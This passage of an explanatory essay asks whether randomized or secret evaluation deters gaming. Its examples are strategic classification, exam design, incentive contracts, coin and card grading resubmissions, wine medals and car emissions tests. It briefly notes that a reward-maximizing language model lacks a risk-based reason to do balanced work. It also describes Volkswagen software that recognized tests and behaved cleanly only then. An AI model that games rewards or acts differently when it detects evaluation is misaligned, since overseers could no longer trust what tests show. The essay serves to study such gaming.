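Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that drawing a classifier at random helps when the attacker can fool each classifier separately but can't fool them all with the same alteration. Their attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not which one the defender will draw. In one small example, where each classifier must separate the classes with a straight line, the best single line is wrong a third of the time under attack, while an even mixture of two lines is wrong a quarter of the time.

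However, they also prove that with only two classes, such as pass and fail, some fixed rule is always at least as robust as the random one. Suppose the random rule accepts an input x with probability h(x). Each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a fixed rule that accepts x whenever h(x) is above α. Averaged over all thresholds, these fixed rules make no more errors under attack than the random rule, so at least one of them must be as good. In the example with two lines, the candidates are "accept if either line accepts" and "accept if both lines accept". Neither is a straight line, so a designer limited to straight lines could not use them. Similarly, the designer in the earlier example needed a coin toss only because they could not check both documents.

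*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to replace a random classifier. The designer makes several random draws in advance, keeps them, and always takes the majority verdict. With enough draws, the resulting fixed classifier is likely to be about as robust as the random one. The two-class theorem fails with more than two classes, where *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) finds that randomness can be crucial. Letter grades may therefore benefit from randomness in a way that pass-or-fail grades don't.

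The two-class theorem is compatible with Braverman and Garg's result because the agents behave differently. The theorem's attacker makes any alteration within a set limit, however small the gain. A strategic agent compares the gain with the cost, so a random rule can deter it. In the two-score example, the random rule is right 75% of the time, while every fixed rule the designer could build from it is right only half the time.

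### Second attempts

So far, every agent has had only one attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that attackers can eventually get past a random classifier by submitting the same input repeatedly. The same approach would work against a noisy grader.

Lucas and colleagues also made three published random defences deterministic by reusing the same random numbers. Against attacks that search for a damaging alteration, two of the defences were about as robust as before. The third adds noise to an image and then cleans it up, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched the original. Most of the protection came from how these defences process an image rather than from unpredictability.

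Retries are especially harmful in strategic classification because they also restore the incentive to manipulate. If applicants in the 100-point example get two free attempts, with a new random cutoff each time, the chance of acceptance at 49 rises from 1/3 to 5/9. Someone at 48 can now gain a 5/9 chance by adding one point at a cost of 1/3, so manipulation is worthwhile again. A designer can avoid this by drawing one cutoff per applicant and keeping it for every attempt. That doesn't work for noisy exams, because the noise changes at each sitting. In the two-score example with noisy features, letting everyone sit the exam twice and keep the better score reduces accuracy from 75% to 62.5%.

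### Misjudged costs and uninformed agents

The designer also has to know what manipulation costs. Suppose moving up a point costs 0.3 in the 100-point example, but the designer thinks it costs 1/3. Under the random rule, the people at 48, 49 and 50 all find it worthwhile to move up to 51, and the total of errors and costs rises from 0.67 to 2.3. With the fixed cutoff at 52, the total also rises, but only from 1 to 1.9.

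A cautious designer can make the chance of acceptance rise more gradually. If it is 5%, 35%, 65% and 95% at scores 48 to 51, nobody gains by raising their score, even if each point takes effort worth only 0.3. Expected errors total 0.8, still fewer than with the fixed cutoff. A rough estimate of the effort is therefore enough, provided the designer errs on the low side. Fixed rules can also tolerate rough estimates. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even though their model of the effort spammers needed to game it was deliberately inaccurate.

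Finding the best rule can be difficult even when the cost functions are known. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broad class of them, but show that no efficient method can get close to the best fixed rule in general, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a locally optimal rule is computationally hard in general.

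The standard model also assumes that agents know the rule and respond perfectly. The fixed cutoff at 52 depends on this, because a qualified person at 50 who hasn't heard about the cutoff will fail. Under the random rule, nobody needs to know or do anything. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that assuming perfect responses makes the theory brittle. If even a small share of agents don't respond strategically, no rule is stable, meaning optimal for the data it produces. The assumption also leads to rules that place an especially heavy burden on qualified people. When the model lets agents respond imperfectly, stable rules exist again and the best cutoff is less strict. Some of the case against fixed cutoffs therefore depends on agents being better informed than real applicants usually are.

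### Revealing the draw before agents respond

In Braverman and Garg's model, agents must act before they learn which rule the designer has drawn. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found a setting where the designer does better by revealing the drawn rule before agents act. In this setting, agents arrive one at a time, and the designer must learn a good rule as they do. An adversary who knows the designer's probabilities, but not the draw, chooses which agent arrives next.

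Suppose there is one type of qualified applicant and 20 types of unqualified ones. A qualified applicant can imitate any unqualified type, or the reverse, with slightly more than 0.5 units of effort. Imitating a different unqualified type takes an unqualified applicant slightly more than 1 unit, so nobody does it. Oddly, a good fixed rule is to accept only one of the unqualified types. Qualified applicants disguise themselves as that type and get in, and the only mistakes are the unqualified applicants who really belong to it. If the designer picks the least common type, at most 5% of decisions will be wrong.

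The designer doesn't know in advance which type that is. If the draw stays secret until applicants have responded, the adversary can make the designer wrong at least about 25% of the time. A rule under which nobody manipulates doesn't help, because it can accept qualified applicants at most about 50 percentage points more often than unqualified ones. It must therefore either reject at least a quarter of the qualified applicants or accept at least a quarter of some unqualified type. Braverman and Garg's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that looking less qualified takes no effort.

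If the designer instead reveals which rule was drawn before each applicant responds, the error rate gradually approaches that of the best fixed rule. Applicants who know the rule respond predictably, which makes it easier to learn from them. The designer can also occasionally announce that everyone will be accepted. An applicant in that round has no reason to disguise themselves, so the designer sees their true features and can work out how every other rule would have treated them.

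If the designer reveals which rule was drawn, the randomness no longer deters gaming, because each applicant faces a known, fixed rule. It then protects the designer only from the adversary who chooses the applicants. Revealing the rule still benefits the designer overall, because qualified applicants in this setting have to change their features to be accepted and can't do so reliably without knowing the rule.

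## Hiding or randomizing what will be rewarded

Noise makes the mark on a given piece of work unpredictable. An examiner can instead mark consistently but keep the content of the exam unpredictable. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics and everyone knows which two the exam will cover. Students have no reason to study the other eight, however noisy the marking is. If the examiner instead draws two topics at random on the day, a student who has learned only two of the ten has a 62% chance of being unable to answer either question.

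### When to announce what an exam will cover

The same unpredictability can discourage students from studying at all. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the problem to policing a road. If there are too few officers to make speeding risky everywhere, announcing where they are at least slows drivers there. Likewise, Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires if students find learning hard, and be less specific with students who learn more easily.

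Suppose an exam covers two of ten topics, and knowing a topic is worth 100 units of effort to a student if it comes up and nothing otherwise. Learning a topic takes an able student 10 units of effort and a struggling student 40. If the examiner announces the two topics, both students learn only those two. If the examiner keeps them secret, each topic has a 20% chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 20 units on average. The able student then learns all ten topics and the struggling student learns none. If more than a fifth of the class is able, secrecy raises the total number of topics learned, but the struggling students are worse off.

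A longer exam would avoid this trade-off. If it covered five topics, learning each one would be worth 50 on average, and both students would learn the whole syllabus. Announcing the topics therefore makes the most sense when testing is expensive and learning is hard.

### Paying for one of two tasks at random

In Lazear's analysis, the exam can cover only a limited number of topics, but *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows that unpredictability can help even when the designer measures everything. The paper traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. More recently, some law schools gamed the published formula behind the U.S. News ranking by cutting their full-time intake to raise median test scores,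 or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks for an employer who wants both done. One task is cheaper for the agent, and only the agent knows which. If e₁ is the effort on the cheaper task and e₂ the effort on the harder one, the agent's cost is

½(e₁ + λe₂)²

where λ, a number above 1, is how many times more a unit of effort costs on the harder task. The employer sees only a measure of performance on each task, equal to effort plus random error.

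If a fixed contract pays the same rate for both tasks, the agent does only the easier one. An employer who knew which task an agent finds harder could pay more for it. Without that knowledge, offering a choice of two contracts, each with a higher rate for a different task, does not solve the problem, because agents do better by choosing the contract that pays more for their easier task and ignoring the other task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed linear contracts can make both kinds of agent work on both tasks.

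The alternative is to toss a coin between two payment rules, without telling the agent the result until the work is done:

w = α + βx + kβy  or  w = α + kβx + βy

Here w is the agent's pay, x and y are measured performance on the two tasks, and α is a fixed sum. The rate for the favored task is β, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the other task counts. An agent who works only on the cheaper task gets high pay if the coin favors that task and low pay if it doesn't. A risk-averse agent can make this gamble smaller by moving some effort to the other task. If r measures the agent's risk aversion, the remaining gap in effort is

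e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

provided that the agent works on both tasks at all, which requires k to be below 1/λ. The gap shrinks as the agent becomes more risk-averse or as the two payment rules become more different.

For example, suppose λ = 1.25, β = 1 and k = 0, so only the favored task pays. Let r be 4 and the variance of the measurement noise 0.02, as in one of Ederer and colleagues' numerical examples. The table compares this contract with a fixed one that pays the same average rate, 0.5 for each task.

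| | Fixed contract | Random contract |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the cheaper task | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Effort on the harder task | 0 | 0.17 |
| Total effort | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Extra pay needed to compensate for risk | 0.020 | 0.042 |

The random contract balances the agent's effort, but total effort falls by a fifth and the cost of risk doubles. Nearly all of the extra risk comes from measurement noise rather than the coin toss, because the random contract bases all pay on one measure instead of spreading it over two whose errors partly cancel, as the fixed contract does. The noise doesn't help balance effort, since its variance doesn't appear in the formula for the gap. Under the fixed contract, the agent would ignore the harder task however noisy the measures were.

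The random contract does better than fixed contracts only if the employer values balance enough and doesn't know which task the agent finds easier. Suppose the employer's benefit is a weighted average of the two efforts that counts the smaller one three times as heavily as the larger. After paying the agent, the employer keeps about 0.046 with the random contract, compared with 0.041 with the best menu of fixed linear contracts.

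Ederer and colleagues consider only contracts in which pay rises or falls linearly with performance. They acknowledge that a complicated fixed contract could give the agent the same incentives for less money, but argue that such contracts are hard to describe and understand. Part of the benefit of randomizing therefore comes from limits on which fixed rules are available, as it did for the random classifiers in the previous section.

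The coin toss also fails if the agent isn't risk-averse enough. In the example, an agent with r below about 0.5 does only the task it finds easier. A risk-neutral agent (r = 0) cares only about average pay, which is 0.5 per unit of effort on either task, so it behaves exactly as it would under the fixed contract.

Unlike Braverman and Garg's random cutoff, this scheme doesn't depend on a promise the employer would later want to break. If the employer can choose the payment rule after seeing the results, an agent who neglected one task can expect the employer to choose the rule that pays more for that task, because that rule costs less. Ederer and colleagues find that this balances effort even better than the coin toss and exposes the agent to less risk.

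### When agents have to guess a fixed rule

When a designer chooses between rules by coin toss, agents know the possible rules and their odds. A designer can instead use one fixed rule and keep it secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the designer's error rate when agents must guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. If this difference is positive, publishing the rule would make the designer more accurate.

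Secrecy can backfire because a designer who expects manipulation sets a higher cutoff. Suppose that people with scores of 0 or more are qualified, and that people will raise their scores by up to 2 points to pass. If the designer publishes a cutoff of 2, everyone between 0 and 2 moves up to 2 and passes, while people below 0 don't try, so the designer makes no errors.

Now suppose the cutoff is secret and people guess that it is 1.9. Those between 0 and 1.9 move up to 1.9 and fail. Those between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are, because they think they have already passed, and also fail. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the designer wrongly rejects 48% of the population. A guess of 2.1 does much less harm, because only the people between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the population, wrongly give up.

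Ghalme and colleagues simulated this case, with each person guessing the cutoff from a sample of past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points with the smallest samples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points with samples of around 100, even though guesses based on that many decisions would have misclassified hardly anyone.

They also prove that secrecy increases the designer's error rate if it changes the result for a share of people more than twice the error rate under a public rule. Everyone in this group passes if the rule is public and fails if it is secret. Passing those who deserve to fail is an error under the public rule, so they make up less than half of the group. The rest deserve to pass, so secrecy creates more errors than it corrects.

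One test used 20,222 loan applications to the lending site Prosper and simulated manipulation. Keeping the approval rule secret reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw the fewest decisions, about half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have approved were wrongly refused. Applicants with few connections on the site would have fewer decisions to learn from, so secrecy would hurt them most.

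These losses depend on the designer setting the cutoff as if everyone knew it. In the example, a cutoff of 0 would produce no errors if the designer kept the rule so secret that nobody tried to adjust. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where hiding the rule reduced errors, and they show that a designer who knows how agents will guess can learn a rule that accounts for those guesses.

Another problem with repeatedly changing the rule is that agents may respond to rules that no longer apply. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who respond to a weighted average of past rules. If each rule gets 90% of the weight of the one after it, the designer can make on the order of ten times as many mistakes in the worst case as when agents know the current rule.

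### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also reveal only part of the rule, as when a technology company tells job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as a truthful hint, in which the designer has one fixed rule and announces a set of rules that includes it. Agents start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, then dismiss any rule outside the announced set.

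Suppose applicants with scores of 500 or more are qualified, the cutoff is 540, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 60 points for a certain pass. If the designer publishes the cutoff, everyone above 480 reaches it, including unqualified applicants. If the designer doesn't publish it, and applicants think it is equally likely to be 540 or far out of reach, they are willing to raise their scores by only 30 points. Unqualified applicants then don't try to reach 540, but neither do qualified applicants between 500 and 510.

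The designer can do better by truthfully ruling out half of the out-of-reach possibilities, measured by probability. Applicants then think there is a two-thirds chance that the cutoff is 540, and aiming for it is worth 40 points of effort. All qualified applicants and no unqualified ones reach 540. But the designer has to rule out exactly the right amount of probability. Cohen and colleagues use a case with this structure to prove that finding the best hint is NP-hard when agents' beliefs can take any form.

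Some hints work only because agents are badly mistaken. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and the cutoff is 2. A pass is worth the effort of raising a score by one point. Publishing the cutoff gives an accuracy of 55%, because everyone between 1 and 1.9 gets in too. Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the designer confirms only that it is one of these. Unqualified applicants between 0.9 and 1.8 move up to 1.8 and fail. Only qualified applicants are close enough to 2 for the 10% chance to justify the effort of reaching it, so accuracy is 100%. This would probably not last, because people who failed with a score of 1.8 could warn the next applicants.

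Vagueness can also stop manipulation. If applicants think the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide enough range, no extra point is worth the effort, so they behave as they would under Braverman and Garg's random cutoff. But the real cutoff is fixed, so qualified applicants just below it always fail, whereas a random cutoff would give them some chance of passing. More generally, in this model, publishing the cutoff minimizes false negatives, while complete secrecy never produces more false positives than publication does. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for a designer who mainly wants to keep unqualified people out than for one who mainly wants to let qualified people in.

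### Which agents unpredictability restrains

Unpredictability works best when the easiest way to prepare for every possible check is to do the work properly. A student who doesn't know which topics will come up may have to learn the whole syllabus, which is what the examiner wants. But if a certain style of writing impresses the marker whatever the question, the student can learn that instead. Drawing the questions at random doesn't prevent this, because the systematic error is in the marking.

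As with other random rules, retries undo the protection. If a coin toss decides which of two tasks is rewarded, someone who does only the easier one but can submit it five times, with a new toss each time, has a 97% chance of being rewarded at least once.

Attitudes to risk matter too. A worker who depends on one salary has a reason to balance their effort, but a company that makes thousands of submissions has much less, because its gains and losses largely average out. A language model trained to maximize its average reward has no such reason. Unpredictability can still influence these agents as it does Lazear's able students, who study a topic if its average reward outweighs the effort of learning it. This produces balanced work only if each task is worth doing for its average reward and effort on one task doesn't make the others much harder.

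## Certification by human judgement: resubmitting for a better grade

Coin graders are noisy, and owners can resubmit a coin as often as they like. Dealers and collectors pay companies such as the Professional Coin Grading Service (PCGS) and the Numismatic Guaranty Corporation (NGC) to grade coins on a scale from 1 to 70. The company seals each coin in a plastic holder labeled with its grade. An owner who dislikes the grade can break the coin out of its holder and send it in again, a practice collectors call cracking out.

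### The coin lottery

Grades from MS-60 to MS-70 (MS stands for "mint state") are for coins that never circulated. A single step up can add thousands of dollars to a coin's price. PCGS (2010) gave the example of an 1880 silver dollar from the New Orleans mint, then listed at $2,000 in MS-64 and $25,000 in MS-65. By 2018 the prices were $1,450 and $14,000, according to Francis's *Crack-outs skew coin ‘pop’ reports*. For the San Francisco version of the same coin, the two grades differed by only $75.

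Graders often disagree about coins near the line between two grades. *High End vs. Low End*, part of an online guide to coin grading, describes a hypothetical coin that three graders out of ten would call MS-65 and the other seven MS-64. The service picks three of the ten at random, and the coin gets an MS-65 if at least two of them favor it. That happens with 22 of the 120 possible panels, so each submission has about an 18% chance of an MS-65. The table extends the example, assuming that each attempt costs $50 in fees and time.

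| Graders out of ten who favor MS-65 | Chance per submission | Average submissions needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Never succeeds | – |
| 2 | 7% | 15 | $750 |
| 3 | 18% | 5.5 | $273 |
| 4 | 33% | 3 | $150 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | $100 |

If the coin is worth $300 in MS-64 and $1,000 in MS-65, the owner should keep resubmitting it when three graders out of ten favor the upgrade, but not when only two do. If the values are $50 and $150, resubmitting only breaks even when half the graders favor the upgrade. For the New Orleans dollar at 2018 prices, a 0.4% chance per attempt would be enough to justify resubmitting. A panel helps, because a single grader would upgrade the coin in the guide's example 30% of the time, but it can't make up for a price jump of more than $12,000. Francis repeats a dealer's story of a 1916 dime that went to a leading service more than two dozen times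 before it came back as MS-65.

Cracking out a coin also risks a lower grade. PCGS removes that risk for customers who leave the coin in its PCGS holder and use the company's regrade service. PCGS breaks the coin out and grades it afresh but never returns it with a lower grade, so the customer can lose only the fee.

The services earn a fee for each resubmission. Bowers (2016), in *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions*, calls the system "mutually profitable" for graders and owners. Not all graders welcome it. "We did not start PCGS to grade a coin 40 times," its co-founder David Hall said (CoinNews, *PCGS’s Big One, PCGS Secure Plus™, Is A Big Deal*, 2010). The services also have reputations to protect. Cobin (2014), in *Rare Coin Grading*, argues that competition keeps standards high, because dealers who buy coins unseen pay less for coins graded by firms they trust less. This should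 punish a firm that grades everything too generously, but buyers will find it harder to notice an occasional lucky upgrade.

According to the online guide, buyers probably don't lose from resubmission, because market prices already assume that a coin in an MS-65 holder only just deserves the grade. But then the owner of a much better MS-65 can't get a fair price without further proof. Another company, CAC, provides that proof by putting stickers on coins that are solid for their grade, and Francis notes that stickered coins usually sell for more.

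Resubmissions also distort the published counts of how many coins exist in each grade. In Francis's example, 40 coins are graded MS-64, and the owners of five of them each fail 14 times before getting an MS-65. The count for MS-64 rises to 110, although only 35 coins are left in that grade.

### Luck or looser standards?

A coin may get a higher grade on resubmission because the service has loosened its standards, rather than because the earlier grade was bad luck. When grades vary by chance, the owner of a borderline coin has to keep resubmitting to get an upgrade, but after standards loosen, many owners of old coins can gain by resubmitting once. A fixed grader would stop those gains too, but only if its rule never changed.

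In 1988, PCGS and NGC both promised that their standards would not change, but Bowers thinks they have. In the 1980s, an investor paid $100,000 for a Morgan dollar, a type of silver dollar, because it was the only one that a leading service had graded Proof 68. By 2016, the two companies had graded more than 350 at that level or higher. But the number could have grown without any change in standards. Owners have submitted more coins, and they tend to resubmit after a disappointing grade and stop after a good one, so noise alone pushes grades upward over time.

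Comparing coins with a written standard gives better evidence. In *Current State of Certified Grading*, Bowers quotes a specialist, Bill Eckberg, who noticed that some cents one service recently graded don't match the pictures of those grades on its website.

The best test would be to resubmit a large random sample of coins. If only noise changed the grades, upgrades and downgrades should roughly balance, at least in the middle of the scale, whereas looser standards would raise the average. But the evidence on regrading consists of anecdotes and small tallies. In *Tell us about your crackout successes and failures*, the collector MEJ7070 (2025) describes removing 33 coins from their holders for an album and later sending them to PCGS. The grade stayed the same for 24, rose for six and fell for three. If upgrades and downgrades were equally likely, at least six of the nine changes would be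 upgrades about a quarter of the time, so the tally is weak evidence about standards. It also doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because at least one coin came from a rival grading company's holder and the album had damaged another.

In *Falling short of MS-70*, Harper reports that a reader removed six coins with a perfect grade of MS-70 from their holders and sent each one back to the company that had graded it. None got a 70 again, and one fell to 67. This suggests that grading is noisy, but the test exaggerates how often grades change. A perfect grade can only stay the same or fall, and coins that have one are more likely than others to have been lucky the first time.

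The magazine Coin World sent 15 coins to eight grading services. According to results copied into Endo's forum thread *Great Article in Coin World This Week*, a 1943 half dollar received grades ranging from AU-58, which is below mint state, to MS-65. The services may have different standards, so this shows how much an owner can gain by shopping around, but not how often one service would grade the same coin differently.

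### Measuring the noise in cards and wine

Researchers have measured noise more carefully in trading cards. Jin, Kato and List (2006), in *That's News to Me!*, had three certification companies and three dealers grade the same 212 sports cards. They rotated the cards among the graders so that any damage along the way wouldn't affect one grader's results more than the others'. The companies didn't know about the experiment.

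Jin and colleagues then compared the grades for every possible pair of cards. Any two companies ranked a pair in opposite orders about 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 10% to 13% for any two dealers. They also fitted a model in which each grader sees a card's true quality plus random noise and applies their own cutoffs. All six graders were noisy. PSA, the oldest and largest company, was about as noisy as the two most experienced dealers, while BGS, the newest, was the most precise. But each grader saw each card only once, so these estimates assume the graders' errors are independent. If all six made the same mistake about a card, the model would treat it as part of the card's quality.

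A seller can exploit both the noise and the different cutoffs. Jin and colleagues describe a seller who sends a card to BGS and, if it gets less than 9.5, cracks it out of its case and tries PSA. If PSA gives it less than 10, the seller cracks it out again and tries a third company, SGC. They write that this is common, but they had no data to measure how common.

Wineries do something similar when they enter one wine in many competitions. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, cite a study of French competitions in which medal-winning wines sold for 13% more. Hodgson (2009) examined 13 US competitions and found 2,440 wines that had entered more than three of them. Of these, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of the gold medalists received no award in another competition. Winning gold in one competition didn't make a wine more likely to win gold in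 another.

In *Fun With Statistics*, Meyer quotes a newspaper account that puts a wine's chance of winning gold at about 9% per competition, so a wine entered in ten competitions has a 61% chance of winning at least one gold. The organizer of one competition called Hodgson's findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

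These results could arise without the medals being random, if each competition had a consistent taste of its own. A winery could then learn which competition likes its style and win there every year, which would be targeted gaming of a systematic error. But Hodgson also gave judges the same wine more than once, and according to the account Meyer quotes, their scores typically varied by four points either way on a scale from 80 to 100. The most consistent judges in one year were only average in others. Four points is often enough to change the medal. At Mundus Vini, a large German competition, wines with 85 to 89 points get silver and those with 90 to 94 get gold.

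De Nicolò and Dubois propose adjusting for how harshly each judge scores, and giving wines different medals only if the difference between their scores is statistically significant. On data from one competition, this made the scores less variable. But a winery that lost could still enter the next competition. A score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini but only silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain.

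### Why hidden rejections keep the lottery going

A wine bottle displays the medals the wine won but not the competitions it lost, and a regraded coin's new holder shows only the latest grade. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model a market with hidden failures. Each seller has a product of high or low quality but doesn't know which. A demanding certifier approves only high-quality products, while a lenient one approves both kinds. The seller can go straight to the lenient certifier or try the demanding one first. If the demanding certifier rejects the product, the seller can still use the lenient one, but the sale is delayed.

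Let ρ be the chance that quality is high, and let δ, a number below 1, be the share of a product's value that survives the delay. Buyers pay S(r) for a product that they think has a chance r of being high quality. In a simple version, where buyers never find out about rejections, trying the demanding certifier first is worthwhile if

ρS(1) + (1 − ρ)δS(r) > S(r)

where r is the buyers' belief about products with the lenient certificate.

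For example, suppose that buyers value high quality at 100 and low quality at 60, that 30% of products are high quality, and that delay costs the seller 10% of the price. If every seller went straight to the lenient certifier, buyers would pay the average value, 72. But any one seller could then expect about 75 by trying the demanding certifier first, so they all do. Buyers realize that every product with the lenient certificate has failed with the demanding certifier, and pay only 60 for it. Sellers end up with about 68 on average, less than the 72 they would get if none of them tried the demanding certifier.

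If certifiers had to publish rejections, a seller who failed would get 60 however other sellers behaved. Trying the demanding certifier would then be worth only 68, so every seller would take the safe route and get 72. Farhi and colleagues show that mandatory disclosure never hurts sellers as a group in their basic model, although buyers may end up knowing less about quality. Certifiers won't disclose rejections voluntarily, because each seller prefers a certifier that keeps them secret. In 2009, the College Board moved toward secrecy by letting students choose which SAT scores to send to universities.

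The certifiers in this model are deterministic. Sellers gamble on the unknown quality of their own products, not on the grader's mistakes, so removing noise wouldn't stop them from aiming high. But sellers have a reason to try the same certifier again only if its grades are noisy, and hidden rejections leave them free to do so. If the label on the 1916 dime had listed every earlier grade, buyers would have seen two dozen MS-64 results before the MS-65, and the owner would have had little reason to keep resubmitting it.

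### Recognizing returned items and grading by machine

A grading service can also discourage repeat attempts by recognizing items it has seen before. In 2010, PCGS introduced a service that scans each coin with a laser and stores a record of its surface. The company said that the system had recognized every returned coin in thousands of tests, even after the coins were scratched. Three graders still judge the coin without seeing the record. According to CoinWeek, a final reviewer then compares the old and new scans and investigates any change in the coin's appearance.

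If the coin hasn't changed, the reviewer could let the old grade stand, but an owner whose first grade was unlucky would then have no remedy. It would be fairer to average all its grades, much as Zhang and colleagues' simulated conference counted a paper's old reviews alongside the new ones.

The scan was optional for most coins. In the forum discussion *Almost 7 years later, how has the Secure Plus service performed?*, a dealer described people who used the regular service to resubmit the same coin 20 times. PSA's *Professional Sports Authenticator Acquires Genamint to Introduce Next-Generation Technology to Grading Process* (2021) announced a similar system for recognizing cards. Neither system stops an owner from taking the item to a rival grading company that has no record of it.

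PCGS also tried to make upgrades less valuable. Along with the scans, it introduced a "plus" for roughly the best 15% to 20% of coins within a grade. If an MS-64+ sells for more than an ordinary MS-64, its owner has less to gain from an upgrade to MS-65. Owners can now also resubmit coins in the hope of a plus, but each step up adds less to a coin's price.

Some companies replace human graders with software. AGS's *Should You Crack and Resubmit a Card?* claims that resubmitting for luck "doesn't work with machines", because the same card always gets the same result. AGS sells the service and offers no test results to support this claim. Even if the software is deterministic, each submission needs a new scan, and dust or a slightly different position could change the grade of a borderline card. A proper test would be to submit the same cards several times under different names.

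PCGS and CompuGrade offered computer grading for coins in the 1990s but soon withdrew it because it didn't sell, according to a paper quoted in *Time at last for computer grading?*. Owners choose who grades their coins, and some may have preferred a grader that might give a different grade on resubmission. The technology may also have been too poor at the time.

A perfectly repeatable grader would end the resubmission of unchanged items to the same company, but people could still alter them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) describes how smoothing a card's rough edges or changing its colors can raise its grade from a 4 to a 5 or 6. Noisy human graders haven't prevented alteration either. Cardlines reports that PSA and other major companies graded hundreds of trimmed cards. A trimming method that fooled a fixed machine once would probably fool it again on similar cards. But if the machine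 had scanned a card before it was trimmed, it could catch the change by comparing scans.

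## Certification by fixed test: building to the test

Until 2017, carmakers had to put each new model sold in the European Union through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver ran the car on rollers through a set series of speeds and accelerations while instruments measured the exhaust. Every carmaker knew the series in advance, so engineers could design for it.

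### Preparing a car for the laboratory

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, list several ways to improve a car's test result. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars, so testers could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over seams, take off the side mirrors and overinflate the tires. Engineers could also tune an engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds in the test cycle. The carmakers funded the facilities that ran the tests.

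Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel ratings with fuel card records from 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars. Each record gave the amount of fuel and the car's mileage. Models released between 1998 and 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For 2014 models the gap was almost 55%. Official consumption had fallen from 6.2 liters per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4, while consumption on the road had only fallen to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since carbon regulation began was false.

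The study checked whether changes in the mix of models, the age of the cars or driving conditions could explain the trend. In its main estimates, the gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points. It grew for all ten of the largest brands in the data, and the differences between models did not widen, which suggests that carmakers were gaming the test across their whole range.

Gaming may have left car buyers better off. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it saves carmakers so much on meeting the carbon limit that lower prices more than make up for the misleading ratings. The extra emissions harm everyone else.

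*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) finds a similar trend in fuel use that German drivers reported to a website. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory, and those registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more. These gaps are smaller than the Dutch ones partly because most of the German drivers own their cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps.

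The EU began to phase in a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Among cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and on-road emissions was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. By 2023, the gap under the new test had grown to 12%. Data from the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021 show a larger gap, 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars with combustion engines, including hybrids, fell by 16%, but their emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

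The largest gap is for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine. On the road, those registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official rating, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. Díaz and colleagues mainly blame the official formula, which greatly overstates how much owners drive on the battery. For example, a car that emits 180 grams per kilometer on its engine and nothing on its battery is rated at 27 grams if the formula counts 85% of its driving as electric. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on the battery, it emits 135 grams.

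A carmaker can benefit from this error without cheating. Selling more plug-in hybrids lowers its official average emissions, whether or not drivers plug them in. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the EU plans to correct the formula in 2027 and that carmakers want the correction cancelled.

### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen went further by installing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing such software in 11 million vehicles. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according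 to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

This kind of gaming works even if the instruments are perfectly accurate, because the car really was clean in the laboratory and behaved differently only after it left. Repeating the test and averaging the results would not have exposed the software, and neither would adding random error to the readings. The software only needed a reliable sign that a test was under way, and a fixed series of speeds provides one.

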